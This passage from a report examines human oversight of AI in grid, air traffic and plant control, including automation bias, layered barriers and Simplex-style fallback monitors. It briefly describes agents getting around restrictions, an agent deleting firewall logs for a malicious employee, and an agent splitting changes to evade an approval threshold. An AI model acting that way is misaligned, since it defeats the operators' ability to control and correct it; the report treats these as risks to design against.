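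The faster group seemed to understand less about the situation. Its members scored lower when observers asked them about the state of the plant during the task, although they rated their own awareness about as highly as the others did. The comparison is not quite fair, because the observers asked the AI group partly different questions, and sometimes asked them earlier. Still, an operator who follows advice without understanding the situation will find it hard to notice when the advice is wrong.

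The speed result is also evidence only of augmentation, because nobody measured how the AI would have done by itself. Its developers had built it for these three failures, so the experiment did not test how people handle bad advice. The participants were mostly chemical engineering students and a few university staff, rather than plant operators.

Many participants with the AI did not use it much. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (2024), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues report that many preferred the on-screen procedures, and that some turned to the AI only when they were short of time. Others didn't notice its suggestions straight away. Participants who tried to follow both the AI and the procedures sometimes thought that the two conflicted, became confused and stopped using the AI. A plant that adds an AI adviser therefore has to make the adviser's wording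 and order of steps match the written procedures.

People did not always prefer a newer format either. The group with colour-coded alarms and paper procedures rated its instructions slightly higher than the other groups rated theirs. In a related comparison, *Human Factors in Alarm Response Procedures*, people with paper procedures had slightly better situational awareness than people with digital ones, and preferred paper.

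### Controllers accept advice that resembles their own

Several experiments have tested AI advice on air traffic controllers, and most measured whether the controllers accepted it. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, describe an early test in which 16 controllers received advice on how to keep aircraft apart. Some of the advice was a disguised replay of their own earlier solutions. The controllers accepted these replays more often than other advice, agreed with them more and responded to them faster.

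Westin and colleagues then tested an AI adviser with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. The controllers first resolved a series of conflicts by hand. Some weeks later, they received three kinds of advice: one matched their own habits, one matched the habits of the group, and one came from an optimiser that ignored both. The kind of advice affected how readily the controllers accepted it and how much they agreed with it. They responded better to the optimiser's advice when it aimed for a distance between aircraft close to the one they preferred.

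Personalised advice may therefore make a tool more popular without improving the team's performance. An AI that repeats a controller's choices cannot correct the controller's errors, so the team will score about the same as the controller alone. Advice can improve a decision only when it differs from what the controller would have done, but controllers are least inclined to accept such advice. Developers could adapt the AI to a controller's style when several solutions are equally safe, such as in choosing which aircraft to turn, while keeping its judgement of whether two aircraft are in conflict independent of the controller's.

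### Explanations and alternatives

A tool can present a single recommendation, explain it, or show alternatives. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, compared three displays with 21 people, some of them student controllers and the others mostly instructors. All three displays showed the same kind of solution to a conflict between aircraft. The first gave only the recommended paths and instructions. The second added a heat map of safe and dangerous areas. The third was a storyboard, which showed the solution step by step, a less efficient alternative and the latest moment to act. Participants rated them from 1 to 5:

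| Statement | Recommendation only | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| It was clear why the system proposed it (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| I felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| I would like to use it in future | 3.22 | 2.23 | 2.78 |

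The explanations made the solution harder to take in, and in the hard conflicts they did not clarify the reasons for it. Hurter and colleagues conclude that explanations are not always necessary and may be more useful in training. But the ratings record opinions about the displays and do not measure whether the displays help a controller catch a bad recommendation. A heat map could still do that even if it takes longer to read.

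The larger analyses differ on whether explanations from AI help. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. In 2026, they found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers, though they did not report the same for synergy. The results may differ partly because of what the explanations contained. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched Hawk and Falcon, the two agents from the trainee exams, on a display that marked which aircraft each agent considered relevant. One controller saw that Hawk was guarding against a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, and objected that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". The display gave the controller a specific fact to check, which showed that Hawk was being too cautious.

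Expert trivia players also benefited from explanations they could check. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament in which 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI agents. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. For a grid operator, a comparable explanation would name the line, the failure and the expected loading, all of which the operator can look up.

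There is less evidence on giving operators several options with arguments for and against each, as GridOptions does. Hurter's storyboard included an alternative and scored poorly for clarity, but it also differed from the plain recommendation in other ways, so the alternative may not explain the low score. Nobody has measured whether operators make better decisions when given several plans than when given one.

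### Confidence figures and deciding first

In the 2024 analysis, showing the AI's confidence had no significant effect on how well teams did, although a confidence figure should help an operator decide when to overrule the AI. One reason may be that the figures are least useful when people and the AI disagree. In the trivia tournament, the AI's stated confidence was barely better than chance at showing who was right in those cases. One question asked for the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, while another gave the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87%. A utility should therefore check a tool's confidence figures on cases where its operators disagree with the tool, because good average accuracy can hide this problem.

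Teams in the tournament's discussion rounds had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. This order lets people think independently and lets researchers see what the AI changed. The teams did better than either the players or the AI alone. They failed to take up a correct suggestion in 3.9% of the cases where it would have helped, and wrong suggestions misled them in 1.7%. When both the players and the AI were wrong at first, the discussion produced the right answer 5.5% of the time.

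A drawback of deciding first is that people then look for support for their answer. Each team had two AI partners, and when one agreed with the team's wrong answer, the team failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time. A second AI adviser in a control room could cause a similar problem if it tends to make the same mistakes as the operator.

The tournament can't show whether deciding first caused the good results, because every team did it. The organisers also wrote questions on which people and AI had different strengths, which makes synergy more likely than in ordinary work. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. A much stronger AI would leave the players fewer errors to correct.

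Amazu and colleagues recommend something similar for process plants. The AI would hold back its suggestion until operators ask for it, so that they rely on their own judgement first. The researchers did not test this, and an operator in a hurry may miss the deadline for a decision while still forming a view. Swissgrid's experience is another warning, because its operators hardly used the Optimizer while they had to stop and consult it.

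### Dividing the work

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after the AI gave its input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task from the start. Their teams beat the better partner by 0.22 on average, but with so few results, this advantage could easily be due to chance. The 2026 analysis also linked some division of labour to better results by both standards. That finding was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

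The day-ahead design for TenneT's control room divides the work this way, with the operator picking the forecasts and the AI searching for plans. The operator would then spend less time second-guessing the AI on the part it does better and more time on the part that depends on knowledge the AI lacks. To divide the work well, a utility would have to test its operators and the AI separately on each part, and repeat the tests when the AI changes, because a new version may be better at a part that used to need a person.

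## When does human oversight fail, and what makes it work?

When a utility hands part of a job to AI, it usually asks an operator to supervise that part, which can be harder than doing the work. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, drawing on process plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave operators the rest, including the hardest cases, such as a fault nobody foresaw. Operators are then less prepared for those cases because the automation has taken over the routine work that kept them in practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

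Bainbridge saw a further irony in asking people to check a machine that does the job better than they do. A computer can weigh more factors, more quickly, than its supervisor can follow, so the supervisor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This argument is weaker when a proposal is easier to check than to find. No operator could repeat TenneT's search through 600,000 ways to reconfigure three substations, but an operator can run the chosen one through a simulator in about a second. The simulation shows whether the plan keeps the grid within its limits, but not whether a better plan exists.

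### Missed errors and wrong advice

People are poor at watching for things that rarely happen. In the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The automation can also hide a fault. If a tank leaks, for example, the controller can keep the level steady by opening the inlet valve further. The operator then sees a normal reading until the valve is fully open and the level starts to fall.

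Good performance encourages complacency. When a system has worked well for months, a busy operator has good reason to check it less often. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a long period without bad consequences can turn this into "learned carelessness".

Operators may also accept the AI's advice even when they have the facts they need to reject it. Psychologists call this automation bias, which means relying on the machine's answer instead of looking at the evidence. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience, so experience alone does not protect operators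 from bad advice.

Checking everything can also make performance worse. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which operators did worse with a computer aid because they still made every decision themselves and had to check the computer as well.

### Lost awareness and lost skill

Situation awareness means knowing what state a system is in, what that implies and where it is heading. Operators who control a plant by hand build this awareness as they work. They remember their earlier predictions and decisions as well as the latest readings. Bainbridge notes that manual operators may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. Someone who has only been supervising lacks much of this knowledge when the software hands over control. The participants with AI advice in the simulated formaldehyde plant seemed to have a similar gap in knowledge.

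Manual skill also fades. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, but after years of supervising may overshoot, correct and overshoot again, as a beginner does. The operator then has trouble telling whether a swinging temperature means that the plant is faulty or that the last correction was too large.

Knowledge of how the plant works also becomes harder to recall without use. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Gaube and colleagues see the same danger with AI. They cite an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies as evidence that AI can erode expertise in safety-critical work.

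Operators notice when they are losing skills to automation. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. They may have done this partly because skill gives operators status among their colleagues and confidence that they could take over.

### Too many alarms and too little time

An alarm system can make up for people's limited attention only if it produces alarms at a rate they can handle. During a serious fault, hundreds of readings may leave their normal range at once, and the alarm that explains the others is easy to miss. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) cites the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery as an accident in which operators faced many alarms and a high workload.

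Johnsen and Park also estimate that people can need 10 minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. They base their work on accident reports, interviews and workshops, so the figure is a rule of thumb rather than a measured average. In the Iberian blackout, only 84 seconds passed between the start of the rapid voltage rise and the collapse. An operator who needed 10 minutes would have had to start at 12:23, when every voltage was still within its limits.

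### Does more automation make failures worse?

If Bainbridge was right, more automation should improve results on ordinary days and make them worse when the automation fails. Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the main evidence for it, their own 2014 meta-analysis, which Onnasch led. It covered 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task.

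The researchers ranked the degrees of automation in each experiment, ranked the results, and measured how well the two rankings agreed with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, which makes three pairs. If the higher degree gives a better result in two pairs and a worse one in the third, tau is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. A value of 1 means that every step up improved the result, and −1 means that every step up made it worse. (The researchers adjusted the calculation for ties.)

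| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked and to hurt when it failed. The fall in workload was a benefit, but so small that the result was borderline. Tau also measures only how consistent the direction was, not how much worse people performed.

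The trade-off was much sharper in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. Tau was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown, though the second figure rests on very little data because only some of the six experiments measured it. The trade-off probably arises because choosing an action forces people to keep track of the situation. Where a utility expects its operators to take over in an emergency, this favours tools such as GridOptions, which leaves the choice of plan to the operator, over tools such as Swissgrid's Optimizer, which acts by itself.

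Most of the 18 experiments used students, so *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the prediction with expert operators in a full nuclear plant simulator. They used a computerised procedure system with one manual version and three degrees of automation. More automation did not make them worse at handling a valve that failed to close, and their situation awareness seemed to improve.

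Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure. The valve broke, but the procedure system kept working, so the study did not show what happens when operators lose the automation or it gives them bad instructions. The study also did not measure routine performance and had only eight crews in each condition. Its awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings mattered, but not whether they knew what the readings were. The operators also reported feeling more out of touch as automation increased.

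The reply is convincing on the main point, because a utility needs to know what happens when its AI is wrong. But it does not show that experiments on students apply to operators, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. Balfe, in *Impact of Automation*, confirmed some of the laboratory results with expert participants in a complex simulation. Wickens and colleagues themselves consider the size of the effect in real workplaces an open question.

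### Rare errors and false alarms

Better AI makes each error harder to catch. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and an operator reviews 50 a day, the operator will encounter an error about once every 20 working days and approve about 999 good recommendations in between.

A utility might add software that warns the operator about doubtful recommendations. Suppose it flags 99% of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 2% of the right ones. That sounds excellent, but consider 100,000 recommendations:

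- 100 are wrong, and the software flags 99 of them.
- 99,900 are right, and the software flags 1,998 of them.

The chance that a flagged recommendation is really wrong is

99 / (99 + 1,998) ≈ 4.7%, or about one in 21.

The operator gets roughly one warning a day, and nearly all are false. There is a 38% chance that a new operator's first 20 warnings will all be false, and by then the operator may be in the habit of dismissing them.

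The warnings are still useful because they reduce the number of recommendations an operator must check carefully to find one error from 1,000 to about 21. One careful check a day is a reasonable request, as long as the utility tells operators that only one warning in 21 is correct. Operators who expect a reliable alarm will otherwise conclude that this one is broken, rather than accept the false warnings as a necessary part of finding the error.

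Reducing false alarms does more good here than catching the last few errors. If the software wrongly flagged only 0.1% of correct recommendations, about half of its warnings would be right. Raising detection from 99% to 100% would barely change that share. It would still help, because an operator who relies on the warnings will probably approve any error the software misses. At 99% detection, that would happen about once in 2,000 working days, or roughly every nine years.

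### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. A person can do that reliably only if four conditions hold:

- *Causal power*: the person can change what the system does, or at least its effects. A stop button that does not work gives no such power.
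- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk and has no conflicting goal that gets in the way.

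All four conditions are matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the job. Strength in one does not make up for the lack of another. For example, an operator may see that a redispatch order is wrong but lack the power to cancel it, or may be able to cancel it but lack access to the line loadings needed to judge it.

The failures described above undermine these conditions. Automation bias and lost awareness reduce access to the facts, and too little time can take away both access and power. Boredom weakens self-control, and learned carelessness can weaken intentions as well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the conditions to research on job design and suggests that people who find supervising meaningful and satisfying are more likely to have fitting intentions. A utility that treats supervising as a low-status job may therefore get worse oversight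 from the same people.

Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility. In their account, an effective overseer is morally responsible for the outcome and has fitting intentions. A company therefore cannot make operators morally responsible just by writing responsibility into their job descriptions.

### The four conditions in air traffic control

In 2026, Gaube and colleagues proposed a framework that uses these conditions to describe who watches what. It separates the task, such as guiding aircraft, from the oversight of that task, which it divides into three layers. *Real-time* oversight means correcting single outputs before they cause harm. *Systemic* oversight means looking for patterns over days or weeks and changing the system. *Compliance* oversight means checking that the organisation follows its rules.

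The researchers worked through air traffic control as an example. The AI in it predicts flight paths, warns of conflicts and recommends solutions. Controllers provide the real-time oversight as part of their ordinary work, since each decision to accept or reject a recommendation is also a check on the AI. Applied to them, the four conditions look like this:

| Condition | What the controller needs | What could undermine it |
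|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Authority to change or reject a recommendation, or switch off a faulty function | A recommendation that arrives too late for any alternative |
| Epistemic access | Radar and flight strips to compare with the AI's predictions, and the reason for each alert | A wrong wind estimate hidden inside a predicted path |
| Self-control | A workload that leaves enough attention for checking | Heavy traffic, or long quiet periods |
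| Fitting intentions | Safety as the first goal, ahead of avoiding delays | Targets that reward quick acceptance of the AI's advice |

Supervisors can protect controllers' attention by splitting a busy sector in two or merging quiet ones. But having two overseers is risky because the controller and the supervisor may each expect the other to step in.

The systemic layer helps with rare errors. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, a controller who reviews 50 a day sees about one error in 20 days and may take it for bad luck. Across 30 such controllers, the system makes about 30 errors in that time, and engineers who study the logs may find that most occurred in strong crosswinds. To trace the cause, the engineers need records of the system's intermediate steps, such as wind estimates, and tools for replaying the traffic. Changes to the software often have to run in simulation for several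 weeks without an incident before controllers use them.

Gaube and colleagues also filled in their template for hiring, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They report that this revealed unclear responsibilities people might otherwise have overlooked. They have not measured whether organisations that use the template have fewer accidents.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Researchers have proposed a remedy for each of the main failures, but they have tested only some of them:

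| Failure | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Manual control for part of each shift, or simulator practice | Mainly reasoning from how people learn |
| Missed errors and wrong advice | Training that includes the AI's mistakes | Experiments, with encouraging results |
| Lost awareness | Displays of what the AI is doing and how certain it is | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Alarm overload | Fewer and better-ranked alarms | Lessons from accidents |
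| Too little time | Staged handover | A technical method, illustrated by scenarios |
| Fear of overriding | Protected authority to refuse | Long use in aviation, without a controlled comparison |

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, where that would be absurd, having them practise on a simulator. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training should teach general strategies for solving problems. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

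Training can also include the AI's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had encountered a system's errors in training became better at spotting them later. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used this kind of training, so the danger may be smaller than their results suggest for operators who have had it. Such training is best done in a simulator. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising the rate of computer errors in live operation, to keep people alert, would make operators distrust the system.

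Displays that show what automation is doing have had mixed results. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that they helped with automation of individual components, but in a third experiment the benefit did not appear for automation that carried out the steps of a procedure. AI agents resemble this second kind of automation, so designers can't assume that showing an agent's activity will be enough. Displays of uncertainty have a similar record. In a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, confidence figures made no significant difference to team results.

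Staged handover gives operators time to work out what has happened before they take over. Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, describes a method for automated drilling called Safe Mode Management. When something unexpected happens, the system moves to a temporary safe state instead of shutting down abruptly or leaving everything to the operator. The research article behind Havtil's account illustrates the risks with three "what if" scenarios, which do not show how much the method helps. The method also requires a safe state that can last for several minutes. A drilling system may have one, but air traffic controllers cannot stop aircraft in flight.

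Operators also have to feel free to override the system. The EDPS points out that they may hesitate for fear of the consequences if the system later proves right. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report after every override may also let a doubtful output pass. A utility could remove this bias by asking for the same short explanation whether the operator accepts or rejects the advice.

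Aviation has a broader protection called just culture, which is part of EU law. Under it, organisations do not punish front-line staff for decisions that fit their training and experience, but still act against gross negligence and deliberate violations. Johnsen and Park consider it one of the main reasons for aviation's safety record. Its effect is hard to separate from that of aviation's other safety practices, but it directly addresses the fear that the EDPS describes.

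### Does the overseer only take the blame?

Critics of human oversight argue that it often protects the company rather than the public. Suppose an operator approves 50 recommendations in an hour, and one of them overloads a line. Managers can point to the logged approval and blame the operator, although nobody could have checked 50 recommendations carefully in that time. Gaube and colleagues accept that overseers can become scapegoats, while the appearance of human control reassures everyone else.

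*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how responsible people feel when software narrows their choices. The 274 participants watched ten videos from an autonomous delivery drone that ran into trouble, for example in bad weather. They had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. Software greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving each group with six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so all participants experienced a failure.

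People with a single option made the best decisions in the first nine rounds and felt the least responsible for the crash, but they did not hold the drone's developer more responsible. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, but their decisions were not significantly better, so the software improved decisions only when it left people no real choice.

The participants were not trained overseers, and no real drone crashed. The experiment measured feelings of responsibility, which can be mistaken. A designer could exploit this by adding a useless second option so that overseers feel responsible for a decision they did not really make. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices and question whether companies should have to provide an overseer when the person adds nothing to safety.

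The term "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where it expressed the demand that people, not algorithms, control decisions about life and death. Johnsen and Park apply it to industry and define it as the ability of a whole system, including its people, technology and organisation, to be under human control to avoid accidents, within the limits of what people can do. By this definition, a system that depends on superhuman attention is not under meaningful human control, even if a person formally approves its decisions.

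After an accident, investigators therefore treat "human error" as a starting point and ask what the person saw, why the action made sense at the time, and which choices about design, staffing or regulation led to it. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down by itself, and Boeing assumed that pilots would deal with unusual situations. According to the EDPS, pilots struggled to override it in emergencies, partly because they had too little information and training. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Investigators who looked only at the pilots' failure to override MCAS would have missed the decisions that left the pilots unprepared.

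The reply justifies oversight only where a company provides the conditions for it. A utility can test whether it does by inserting wrong recommendations into simulator sessions, at a realistic workload, and counting how many its operators stop in time. If they stop very few even after better training and displays, naming an overseer adds little safety and mainly creates someone to blame. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge advised building a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. Bainbridge argued that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

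## What limits the harm if the AI is wrong?

People who supervise an AI will miss some of its errors, so a utility also needs barriers that limit the harm from those errors. Engineers put several barriers between the AI's proposal and the equipment because each one lets some errors through.

### One wrong order and five barriers

Take the earlier example of two power lines from a windy coast to a city, where the remedy was to produce 30 MW less on the coast and 30 MW more near the city. Suppose an AI agent gets this backwards. The combined flow would rise from 130 MW to 160 MW. Five barriers could limit the harm:

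1. *Limits on what the AI may touch.* The agent can send only certain commands to certain equipment. These limits would stop it from opening a circuit breaker or changing a relay's settings, but they let this order through, because adjusting power plants is the agent's job.
2. *An action check.* This is a test, separate from the AI, that blocks a proposed action if it would break a stated limit. Here it simulates the loss of one line, finds 160 MW on the other, and blocks the order.
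3. *Human approval above a threshold.* If the check fails, the order still needs an operator's approval, because the utility requires it for any change above, say, 10 MW. An operator who knows that the coast is windy has a good chance of spotting the mistake, though a busy one may approve it anyway.
4. *Independent protective devices.* The relays do nothing at first, since the lines would carry only about 86 MW and 74 MW. If one line then fails, the other has to carry 160 MW, and its relay disconnects it. The relay saves the line, but the city loses both.
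5. *Fallback.* The utility switches the AI off, and conventional software and operators take over. They can reverse the order, but power plants need several minutes to respond, so this helps only if no line fails in the meantime.

In this case, only the action check and the operator can stop the order before it takes effect. An agent could also make the whole change without approval by adjusting the plants in steps of 10 MW, so the utility should apply the approval threshold to the total change over an hour or so.

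A check on the AI's actions can use fixed rules, a simulation or both. A rule such as "never increase the flow on a congested route" runs quickly and is easy to inspect, but it covers only the problems its writers thought of. A simulation can reveal indirect effects, such as an overload on another line, but only if its model and data are accurate.

### Limits on what the AI may touch

Narrow limits make an AI easier to test. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) describes a learned controller that regulated the level of a single tank in the chemical industry, where a classic controller could not. Engineers can test such a controller for its intended use because it has few inputs and outputs. An agent that can read email, write files and send commands has far more ways to go wrong than anyone can test.

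Even a language-model agent can work within narrow limits. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes agents that respond to faults in a simulated chemical plant. The agents can change the targets of eight control loops within set ranges, change the feed rate, start a spare pump or request a few auxiliary operations, such as emergency cooling. They can't move a valve directly, retune a controller or change the limits at which the plant's protective devices act.

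Companies often grant broader permissions than a task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to a company's files. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow this. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only when an agent starts, since an attacker could exploit a permission that should have expired.

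Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that AI agents took unintended actions on real computer systems that year, and that some of these actions got around restrictions. A utility should therefore enforce its limits outside the model instead of relying on the model to follow them.

### The Simplex design

A fallback is most useful if it takes over before the AI has caused a problem. The Simplex design pairs a complex controller, which nobody can fully verify, with a simple one that engineers trust. A monitor lets the complex controller run while the system is safe and switches to the simple one when the system nears its limits.

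Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but can't verify a faster one. They give the fast program a time limit and let it rearrange the items, but not change, add or delete any. A short verified routine then checks that the list is in order, which takes much less time than sorting it. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list. The result is always correct, however bad the fast program is, and Sha points out that this would hold even if a person did the sorting instead of the fast program.

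Engineers often can't tell whether a command to a physical system is correct, but they may be able to calculate whether the simple controller could bring the system back to safety after the command is carried out. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept the rest.

The timing of the switch depends on how fast the simple controller works. Suppose an AI controls the flow into a water tank that overflows at 10 metres. The level can rise by up to 0.2 metres a minute, the monitor checks it once a minute, and the simple controller needs three minutes to close the inlet valve. The monitor has to switch when the level reaches

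10 − 0.2 × (1 + 3) = 9.2 metres.

If the valve took ten minutes to close, the limit would be 7.8 metres, and the AI could use much less of the tank. A faster fallback therefore lets the AI operate over a wider range.

The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. The backup uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Sha argues that the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range the backup can handle.

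Sha sets three conditions for such a design. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or the software that supervises both. The simple controller must run in time. It must work correctly despite every fault the designers assumed could happen. An AI agent that could edit the monitor's settings would break the first condition, even if it never edited them.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller does not need to do everything the complex one does. For the tank, closing the valve is enough. Engineers also do not need to understand the complex controller to use this design. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes a version called Black-Box Simplex for controllers whose inner workings are unavailable, as is usually the case with commercial language models.

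Power grids are harder to protect this way because they have no safe state as simple as a closed valve, and shutting down a grid is the outcome everyone is trying to avoid. The monitor also has to measure the right thing. Before the Iberian blackout, the steps operators took to reduce oscillations raised the voltage but kept it within its permitted range, so a monitor that compared voltages with their limits would have accepted them all. The monitor would have needed to calculate whether the remaining equipment could bring the voltage down again if power plants began to trip.

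Monitoring of this kind is still uncommon for AI in infrastructure. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed AI agents in four fields, including power systems, and found limited use of formal verification and runtime monitoring in all of them. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) identifies the same gap in communication networks and suggests Simplex as a model for filling it.

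### Google's cooling system

In 2016, Google introduced an AI system that only made recommendations about cooling its data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that operators learned from the advice but found it took too much effort and supervision to carry out. The operators asked whether the company could get the same savings without the manual work. In 2018, Google gave AI direct control of the cooling in several data centres, with layers of safeguards around it.

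Every five minutes, the new system collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the AI chose the actions with the lowest predicted use that met its safety constraints. The AI ran in the cloud and sent these actions to the data centre, where a local control system checked them again before carrying them out.

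Google describes eight safety mechanisms. They match the barriers described above, except that no person approved individual actions:

| Barrier | Google's version |
|---|---|
| Limits on the AI | A deliberately narrow operating range |
| Action check | The AI discarded actions in which it had low confidence, and the cloud and local systems each checked the rest against their own constraints |
| Human control | Operators could override the AI or leave AI control at any time |
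| Protection | Continuous monitoring, with an automatic switch to a neutral state if the AI broke a safety constraint |
| Fallback | A smooth transfer to the conventional rules already used on site |

The narrow operating range made the system safer but reduced the savings, as Gamble and Gao acknowledge. Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, and Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured. The company's own account reports no violations, but it gives no figures for how often the checks rejected an action or operators took over, so it is hard to know how much each layer contributed.

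Two checks are also less useful if both rely on the same readings. If a faulty sensor shows 22 °C in a room that is at 30 °C, an order to reduce cooling could pass both the cloud's constraints and the local ones. Gamble and Gao do not say whether the two layers used separate sensors.

### How much does independence matter?

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 that an AI proposes is unsafe, and a check misses 1 unsafe action in 100. If the AI's errors have nothing to do with the check's errors, the share of actions that are unsafe and get through is

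1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of the unsafe actions come from bad data that also misleads the check. In the example of the two lines, a meter might report the flow in the wrong direction. The AI then orders more wind power because it calculates that this will relieve the lines, and the simulation confirms the mistake because it starts from the same reading. The check misses all of these actions, plus 1 in 100 of the rest:

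1/1,000 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109, or about 1 in 9,200.

The check has the same accuracy as before on nine-tenths of the unsafe actions, yet about eleven times as many now get through. Further improvements to the check hardly help:

| Unsafe actions caused by shared bad data | Other unsafe actions that the check misses | Unsafe actions that get through | Average time between them, at 50 actions a day |
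|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 5.5 years |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 9,200 | 6 months |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 6.5 months |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50,000 | 2.8 years |

Making the check ten times better adds about two weeks to the time between unsafe actions, while reducing the shared errors from 10% to 1% adds more than two years. A utility with money for only one improvement should therefore usually buy a separate sensor rather than a more precise simulation.

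Systems that run identical software can fail together, as can systems that share data. *GURU* (2026), which proposes a Simplex-like design for teams of AI agents, cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern about common-cause failures is a software fault that every copy contains. The established defence is design diversity, or using systems that work in different ways. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the same reasoning to learned components, where different algorithms or kinds of sensor reduce the failures that two systems share.

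Staff can provide diversity too. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training them to test an AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. An operator who phones the wind farm and learns that its turbines are at full output has information that doesn't depend on the faulty meter.

### Testing the checks in a simulated chemical plant

Vyas and Mercangöz published one of the few direct comparisons of action checks in November 2026. Their simulated plant turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, then purifies the acetone in a distillation column. It has 22 alarms and 11 interlocks, which are protective devices that override other commands when a reading passes a limit. Six of the interlocks stop the whole plant.

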